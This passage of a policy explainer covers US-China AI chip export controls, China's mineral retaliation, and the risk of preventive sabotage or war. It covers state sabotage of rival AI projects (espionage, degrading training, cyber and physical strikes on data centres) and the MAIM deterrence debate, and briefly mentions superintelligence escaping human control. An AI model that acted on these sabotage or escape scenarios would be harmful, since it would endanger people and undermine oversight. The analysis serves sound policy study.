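Graylin and Rosenwasser disagree that the United States needs a lead before it can be careful. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, and more than 700 models had gone through one by the end of 2025. The requirement shows that China is willing to delay its companies' products. It is weaker evidence that China would hold back a dangerous model, because the assessment is largely about controlling the content models give the public.

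A lead over China doesn't remove the competition among American companies. If Anthropic is six months ahead of Moonshot but only six weeks ahead of OpenAI, it can't pause for six months without falling behind OpenAI. The American developers would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the government required it.

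## How has China answered?

China has answered American controls mainly by restricting exports of minerals that foreign industries can't quickly get elsewhere. It has also investigated US chip companies, discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips and begun to control exports of its own AI technology. Its limits on rare earth exports have done the most to change American policy.

### Memory chips, gallium and germanium

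China's first big target was Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May 2023, seven months after the first US chip rule, China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, citing security risks. Micron warned that it could lose more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. The ban did China little harm, because customers could buy memory from South Korean or Chinese companies instead.

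China next restricted exports of two minerals, gallium and germanium. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licence requirement for ASML's newer immersion machines, China announced that exporters of both would need licences from August. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar, phones and the lasers that link chips in data centres. Germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. AI processors are made of silicon, so the measure could not stop Nvidia from making them.

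On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond to the United States "in principle", and began checking buyers of graphite more strictly. The US Geological Survey had estimated a few weeks earlier that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of annual output, though the loss would fall heavily on a few industries. Some buyers got around the ban. Reuters found in 2025 that US imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, although neither country mines much antimony.

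China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension is currently due to end on 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). But China still forbids exports of these and other dual-use goods to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

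### Why rare earths gave China more leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Their ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is slow and polluting, and can take hundreds of tanks of solvent, one after another. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets worldwide and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets.

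Chipmakers need rare earths at several steps. The motors that position a wafer in a lithography machine to within a few nanometres use rare-earth magnets. Yttrium oxide coats the inside of etching chambers to stop the reactive gas from eroding the walls and dropping particles on the wafer. Cerium oxide polishes wafers flat between layers.

Chip factories use small amounts of rare earths, so they can stockpile them. Carmakers are more exposed because a car contains dozens of small motors and can't leave the factory without all of them, even if the missing motor's magnet costs only a few dollars. China's leverage over American chip policy therefore came largely from industries unrelated to AI.

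On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

The two governments agreed to cut tariffs on 12 May, but the United States soon accused China of holding back licences for mineral exports. At the end of the month, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Later that month, the United States promised licences for the H20, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal on magnets. If Lutnick was right, China had used its controls on mineral exports to reopen sales of an AI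 chip that Washington had judged too risky three months earlier.

The second round followed the BIS rule of 29 September 2025 on companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China extended its controls to five more rare earths. It also restricted certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China claimed authority over some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. It planned to review each export for making chips of 14 nanometres or finer, or for AI with possible military uses. That would have given Beijing a say over supplies to TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

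Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both sides backed down. China paused its October rules and the United States paused its ownership rule, each for a year. Both pauses now run to 10 January 2027.

The April controls are still in force. In November 2026, rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

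Replacing Chinese rare earths takes years. After China cut off supplies to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the US defence department invested in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. The company plans to open a new magnet factory in 2028 and eventually make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about a sixth of what China exported in 2024. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures, will be harder to replace because China has done almost all the refining.

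The United States may therefore depend on Chinese magnets for about as long as China depends on foreign lithography. Both countries are spending heavily to end this dependence, and progress by either one reduces the other's leverage.

| Chinese measure | What came just before | Cost to the other side | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, August 2023 | Dutch limits on lithography machines | Exports stopped for weeks while companies applied | In force |
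| Mineral ban on the United States, December 2024 | US controls on memory and machines | Up to $3.4 billion for gallium and germanium, by a US estimate | Suspended to 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | US tariffs | Factory closures; magnet exports down 74% in May | In force, with more approvals since June 2025 |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | US rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms | Little, because China paused them within weeks | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

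### Investigations and refused chips

China has also used its competition law. On 9 December 2024, a week after the new US controls, its market regulator began investigating Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which US export controls make difficult. In September 2025, the day after Washington blacklisted 23 more Chinese organisations, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips. Two days later, during trade talks between the two governments in Madrid, the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

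These investigations did far less damage than the magnet shortage, but they gave China a concession to offer in negotiations. According to the White House's summary of the Busan deal, China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The pressure on Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's chips is different, because Beijing has not clearly asked for anything in return for lifting it. In August 2025 officials questioned companies about their H20 orders. The Financial Times reported that the officials were reacting partly to a television interview in which Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The next month, the internet regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters then reported that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

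These orders make more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers than as retaliation alone, because they harm Chinese developers as well as Nvidia. Nvidia's own halt in shipments could have a similar effect. Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, expect the halt to speed up the move to Chinese chips for running models. One of them acknowledges that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Beijing seems willing to accept that, though it let in some H200s in August 2026.

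### China's controls on its own AI

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need permission. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. The draft also lists methods for designing AI chips from several dies, placed side by side or stacked. Huawei relies on these methods to make up for weaker manufacturing.

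The controls would not apply to most current Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Open-source exports and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing.

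The exemption for public technology protects people who already use DeepSeek's published weights, but it may not cover the release of new models. A model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the first release could itself count as an export. If so, Beijing could examine strong open-weight models before the rest of the world has them.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) says this duty began at once, even for exports already under way. A lawyer quoted there thinks it could also affect cross-border investments and company sales. Registration can be quick, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release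 models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Officials describe the draft as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The commerce ministry says one purpose is to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI to write and modify malicious software. Washington gave a similar reason for restricting Anthropic's models in June. But China can also use the list as a bargaining tool. In August 2020, after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the list. From then on, any sale that included TikTok's algorithm needed Beijing's consent.

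China has also tried to keep AI companies and their staff from leaving. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had told two of the founders not to leave the country. In April, China's planning agency prohibited the sale. The case shows other founders that moving their headquarters abroad does not put a company out of Beijing's reach. American newspapers had already reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports.

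### What the leaders have traded

At Busan in 2025, the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10% and suspended its ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended its mineral measures and agreed to buy soybeans. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Less than six weeks later, he allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and said that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively. Neither government published any Chinese concession in exchange for the H200.

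Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings set up bodies to discuss trade and investment and produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also led to a dialogue on AI risks, with a channel for reporting serious incidents, and a two-month extension of the truce.

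The truce has not prevented retaliation over matters outside it. The United States restricted Chinese communications equipment and banned imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour. China responded in August 2026 with five measures at once, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a report by a Japanese centre for trade security. These included tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, sanctions on seven American companies and an investigation into imported printers and copiers. China still went ahead with the September summit.

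China also keeps leverage by delivering on its promises slowly. "They won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once," Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters in AsiaOne's report on the summits. China is on course to meet its soybean promise for 2026 but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it agreed to.

### A new rule on the way to Shenzhen

The Commerce Department announced the rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day he met Xi. AsiaOne notes that Trump had also threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings, so the rule may have been a negotiating tactic.

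The evidence for that is thin. The Megaspeed scandal had already put the administration under pressure to act, and its officials were divided. Trump said one camp wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both acceptable. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, is quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) as saying that officials in Beijing see these divisions as a cause of the new limits. She thinks this gives China a reason to protect its relationship with Trump himself.

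China condemned the rule angrily but responded mildly in practice. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi greeted Trump warmly, and China's official account of their talks did not mention chip controls. China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban run out, but on 24 November it extended the suspension.

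Timing may explain some of this restraint. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The truce ends on 10 January and the suspension of the mineral ban on 27 January, while data-centre operators have until 17 February to get licences. China can wait to see how strictly BIS applies the rule and still bring back the mineral ban before most of its companies lose their rented chips.

### Do AI controls make good bargaining chips?

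*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that both recent US administrations have wrongly treated advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It argues that chips won't be a lasting chokepoint because of smuggling, better algorithms and the gains from using AI widely, and that frequent policy changes leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. It proposes instead that the United States and its allies jointly control several things at once, including large training runs, cloud access and the queries people can send to a model.

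These points are a stronger case against relying on chip controls long-term than against trading them away. If a control will lose its value as China's chips improve, a government that wants something for it should trade it soon. The 2025 negotiations also show that China wanted some of these controls lifted enough to approve magnet exports in return. A supporter of bargaining could add that the United States had few better options while its car factories were short of magnets.

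Bargaining has drawbacks that the Chatham House comment leaves out. China learned in 2025 that restricting minerals could win back access to chips, which gives it a reason to restrict them again. China's concessions are also easier to reverse, since it can stop approving magnet exports next month, while the United States can't take back a chip it has sold. Licences for rented compute would be safer to trade, because an operator can cut off a customer who is still training a model. A suspended rule, like the one on affiliates, is also easy to bring back.

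Congress may settle part of the argument. If the defence bill's 18-month ban on Blackwell sales becomes law, Trump could not offer Xi those chips in Miami, whatever China offered in return.

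## Could the restrictions lead to sabotage or war?

China has so far responded to American controls with its own trade restrictions, and neither government has admitted to attacking the other's AI projects. But a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack or sabotage its rival's projects while it still can, which strategists call preventive action. The United States could also be tempted to attack if its controls failed and China pulled ahead.

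### When would an attack look worthwhile?

Suppose a government thinks its rival will gain lasting dominance with probability p, and that this would cost it 100. It can wait, or it can act at a cost of 20 and halve the danger. Waiting has an expected cost of 100p, while acting has an expected cost of 20 + 50p, so acting is cheaper once p exceeds 0.4. In general, acting pays when

p > cost of acting ÷ (100 × share of the danger removed).

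The table shows how this threshold moves, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Cost of acting | Danger removed | Acting pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | Half | 0.4 |
| Less trade to lose | 15 | Half | 0.3 |
| Weaker means of attack | 20 | A quarter | 0.8 |
| Covert sabotage | 2 | A tenth | 0.2 |
| War with a nuclear power | 60 | Half | Never |

American controls can change every number in China's calculation. They raise p by making it more likely that the United States will reach a decisive form of AI alone. They also reduce trade, so China has less to lose from a conflict. But they can weaken China's ability to attack, since with fewer chips it can run fewer AI systems to search for flaws in a rival's software, although they do little to weaken its missiles or submarines.

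Covert sabotage has few downsides for the state that carries it out, so it can be worthwhile even when p is fairly low. A war between nuclear powers could easily do more harm than the danger it removes would, in which case no value of p would justify it. The controls are therefore much more likely to provoke sabotage than a deliberate war, though sabotage could still escalate into war if each side hit back harder.

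Leaders act on what they believe p to be. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines how this pressure might apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at most tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The newsletter points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could therefore make an attack more likely.

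IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains why China might come to hold these beliefs. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a small lead could grow quickly, and the leader could then interfere with rivals and build new weapons. China would be no safer if the United States lost control of its superintelligence.

China also has reasons to think a lead would be temporary. Its developers have been matching American models within four to eight months, partly by copying them. RAND argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the technology's risks. Smuggling, distillation and open-weight models weaken the controls, but they also give China less reason to attack. Stricter enforcement would make the controls more effective but leave China less confident that it could catch up.

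### Could the United States strike first?

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers what Washington should do if China were about to reach AGI first. He wants the government to assess diplomatic pressure, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before the system was finished. The government would have to work out which sites to hit, what intelligence would justify an attack, and how likely the attack would be to start a general war. The report also calls for drills, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

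William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". The Chinese outlet Guancha said the idea would push technological competition straight into a hot war. Stokes recommends preparing options in case China makes a surprise breakthrough, so both reactions make the report sound closer to a call for attack than it is. But Chinese planners who learn of American drills can't be sure that Washington would use the plans only in that case.

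In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

A closer precedent dates from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964. Unlike today, China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. If that attack looked too risky, a strike on a Chinese data centre should look much worse, unless leaders believed that AGI would be far more decisive than the bomb was.

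Chip controls reduce this American temptation by making China less likely to develop advanced AI first. They can therefore make an American attack less likely while making a Chinese one more likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for containing these pressures comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each state refrains from trying to dominate the others through AI because it expects them to sabotage the attempt.

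The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But a state practising MAIM threatens to sabotage its rival's AI before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

A state could escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage to find out how far its rival has got. It could then covertly interfere with training to make the model worse than its developers expected. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and finally attack the site physically. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is a precedent for covert sabotage. It damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

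Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this threat to be stable on its own. They say states need to be able to see one another's large AI projects, and the projects have to stay vulnerable. They also want governments to explain in advance what they would regard as a bid for dominance and how they would respond, so that a minor act of sabotage isn't mistaken for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

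The plan also includes chip security, mainly to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Governments would record where every high-end chip is, much as they account for nuclear material, and inspectors would check that the chips are still there. Chips could also confirm their location and stop working without a valid licence.

Beijing could see these functions very differently, because if the United States can stop a licence from renewing, it can disable a Chinese data centre without attacking it. China's regulator already treats American proposals to track chips as a possible back door. Rivals would be more likely to trust a location check that they both operate, because neither side could use it to switch off the other's chips.

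### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, gave the most detailed early criticism of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

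One objection is that nobody knows when to attack, because AI improves through many small steps, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a clear event. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line, which a rival would cross by letting a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human direction. They add that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid it would answer with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

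Their red line is still hard to apply because AI can gradually take over more of a developer's research, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the remaining human researchers stopped making the important decisions. Anyone can be confident of staying below even an ambiguous threshold for attacks on a power grid by leaving the grid alone, but an AI developer has to keep working close to the line to remain competitive.

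AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a second problem, arguing that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM assumes. A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what its chips are doing. The RAND critics feared that governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and often misread what they saw, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that talks and inspections under MAIM would reduce it.

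They are right that governments would spy on each other's AI projects even without MAIM, but threatening to act on poor intelligence is more dangerous than having it. American controls may also make the intelligence worse. The November 2026 rule on rented compute gives Chinese developers a reason to move training from Malaysian data centres, which the United States can pressure, to sites inside China. Developers with smuggled chips have another reason to hide their work.

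The critics also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced training needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI developers is lax. The scale of the attack needed depends on the attacker's goal. Stopping one training run might mean disrupting one or two large sites, while keeping a country from ever building AGI could mean attacking hundreds of sites repeatedly. Limited sabotage is the more believable threat, but it would only delay the rival.

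Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a country from trying to win the race. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If sabotage would succeed 70% of the time, trying still leaves a 30% chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would push states towards less dangerous ways of developing AI and force them to spend money on protection. The threat can work this way if rivals tolerate the less dangerous development, because a country then has something to lose by racing.

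Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is plausible as a prediction that states will spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. It is more demanding as a recommendation, because governments would have to keep their own projects vulnerable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a developer's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let a rival state see in and interfere. American developers are trying to strengthen their defences, and a company would struggle to justify to its customers leaving an opening for Chinese intelligence.

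### Does game theory predict a race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two identical countries would choose to race. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. In the model, exactly one of them will reach AGI first.

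The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Whenever at least one accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. Accelerating alone is better than joining a cautious rival if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

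The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from its better chance of coming first. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of shared cost.

| Choices | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop at a normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
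| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious. When the cost is 25, each country does best by matching the other (a coordination game), so mutual caution can last if both expect it.

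Mutual caution still requires trust, because at the higher cost a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 36% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. They argue that the assumptions that make winning attractive, especially the prospect of a decisive military advantage, also make a race extremely dangerous. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

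Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the costs that supporters of racing underestimate. The argument therefore depends again on the size of c, which the mathematics can't determine. Someone who thinks accelerated development is only a little riskier will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe will see a coordination game.

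Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. A country that accelerates might gain an advantage for one round before its rival starts to race too. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose the two countries' payoffs before AGI arrives are the same whatever they do. Accelerating first then benefits a country only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds is above 62.5%. Cooperation can therefore survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side quickly notices when the other accelerates. Cooperation is harder to sustain as AGI gets closer or if a developer can hide its work for longer.

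The model assumes the two countries are equally matched, but chip controls are meant to prevent that. Suppose controls leave China with a 20% chance of winning at a normal pace, and that accelerating alone would raise it to only 25%. China would gain 0.05 × 80 = 4 from its better odds, less than the 10 it would lose by accelerating, so it would have no reason to accelerate first. Its expected payoff at a normal pace would be 36, compared with 84 for the United States. The controls would have made racing less attractive to China but given it more to gain from damaging the leader, an option the model doesn't include.

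*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as one of the choices. The simplest version is again a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better with sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

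Repeating the game can support cooperation in one RAND study but intensifies competition in the other, which is a reason not to treat either as a forecast. In both studies, shared danger makes cooperation easier. The games also simplify what happens when leaders disagree about the danger. If Washington rates the danger at 10 and Beijing rates it at 25, Washington will accelerate and Beijing will do better by following.

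### Do chip controls make an attack on Taiwan cheaper?

Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, so a war there would stop most of the world's supply. Some people argue that China's need for Taiwanese chips helps protect the island, and that denying China those chips removes some of the protection. If only American companies can buy the best chips, a war would hurt them most.

Cutting China off from Nvidia chips entirely would only slightly reduce its direct losses from a war over Taiwan. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cost China 16.7% of its annual output in the first year, or about $3 trillion. Nvidia's largest yearly revenue from China, $25 billion, is less than 1% of that. China also still buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other products that the AI controls don't cover.

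This comparison leaves out how much China might gain by hurting its rival. If AI decides which country will be stronger, denying the United States new chips could be worth far more than the chips cost. Stopping production at TSMC's factories would be enough to leave Huawei as one of the few large suppliers still making AI chips. China would not need to capture the factories, and would have trouble running them anyway because they depend on foreign machines, parts and software.

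But stopping production would not remove the American lead quickly. The five largest American owners have about 12 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.9 million owned by Chinese companies. Huawei's planned 2026 output of its main chip equals about 450,000 H100s. At that rate, Chinese companies would need about 25 years to match this American stock. In practice the gap would close faster, because old chips would wear out and Huawei would expand. TSMC has also begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, so a war would not end American production entirely.

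The controls therefore mean that China would lose less by attacking Taiwan, but the difference is probably small compared with the military risk and the wider economic damage. The argument becomes more serious if Chinese leaders come to think that a permanent American lead is near. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the contest over AI, so the controls are unlikely to be the main reason for a war, but they could affect its timing if Beijing was already willing to fight.

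### How far does the comparison with Japan in 1941 go?

People who fear that technology controls could start a war often cite the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and Japan had perhaps two years' supply in storage. Its leaders decided to fight before the stocks ran out. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and began a campaign to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

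This fits the calculation at the start of this section. Under the embargo, each month of waiting left Japan worse off, and Japan thought it could replace the lost oil by force. Officials can also make a restriction harsher than their leaders intended. President Roosevelt seems to have wanted some oil to keep flowing, but the officials who controlled Japan's frozen money did not release it to pay for exports. A chip policy that depends on case-by-case licences can tighten in the same way, without anyone deciding to stop all sales.

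But AI chips, unlike oil, keep working for years after a country buys them. Losing its oil imports would eventually have stopped Japan's navy, but a complete chip ban would only slow the growth of China's computing power. China also makes chips of its own, while Japan could produce little oil at home. And Japan could capture oil fields and restart them, whereas China can't expect to capture Taiwan's chip industry in working order.

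The political circumstances differ too. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States wanted it to withdraw. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941. China today can also retaliate without fighting, as it did when its limits on magnet exports helped reopen sales of the H20. More than four years of chip controls have not led to war.

A complete ban on parts and servicing for foreign chipmaking machines would most resemble the oil embargo. If the machines stopped within a year, as some experts expect, China would face a visible deadline and a shrinking supply of all advanced chips, including those for phones. A gradual limit on new machines is less dangerous because it gives China more time to adapt and sets no single date by which China must act.

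### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Both would make their societies harder to damage, including by protecting and dispersing data centres so that nobody could gain much by striking first.

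Mazarr's proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually, in some fields before others, and that discoveries will still take years to turn into weapons or factories. No country would then gain total control in a single moment. Mazarr says most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a similarly gradual competition. A rival that shares this view has little reason to start a war over the next model.

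The disagreement is clearest on whether to protect data centres. Mazarr thinks protection makes both sides feel safe, just as protecting nuclear forces removed the advantage of striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues think heavy protection can look like preparation to seek dominance. Mazarr's view is more convincing if AI gives its owner only gradual advantages. But if a few months of automated research could produce overwhelming power, rivals would fear a data centre they could not disrupt, even if its owner had peaceful intentions.

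A promise not to attack is also easy to break, and reassuring gestures can be misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation suggests that it is risky to rely on gestures that neither side has explained beforehand, though it can't show how real leaders would behave.

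*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts still more weight on resilience. Under its strategy, the United States would aim to survive an unfavourable outcome of the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new military uses of AI. This has the advantage of needing no agreement with China. It can also reduce the motive for preventive action, because a country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack. But the strategy does little about an AI system that escapes human control, which could harm even a well-prepared country.

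Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI exists, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. If the chance of war were 3% a year, shortening that period from four years to two would reduce the total risk from about 11% to 6%. But if the faster race doubled the yearly risk, the total would be about 12%. The argument depends on governments feeling no more threatened when AI improves faster, which seems unlikely.

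### Agreed limits and the value of a lead

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems that would let them halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under such a system and high when countries rely on threats of sabotage. They think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, so they accept a long halt that many governments would consider too great a sacrifice. The monitoring needed for a halt could also support a milder agreement, such as a limit on the largest training runs.

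Inspectors could check such a limit by counting the chips that leave the few factories able to make them and by monitoring large data centres with the methods already described. But as China's chipmaking advances, it adds factories that only Beijing can open to inspectors. If the controls speed up China's chipmaking, they may make a future agreement harder to verify, even if they help to delay China's AI development in the meantime.

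Imperfect monitoring could be enough, because in the repeated game each side mainly needs to detect cheating soon enough to respond before AGI arrives. A system that reliably found large violations within a month would be much more useful than one that eventually found every small violation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an agreement needs a believable way to stop violators, and they see the threat of sabotage as a starting point. Governments could instead begin with trade penalties, which are easier to reverse and less likely to start a war.

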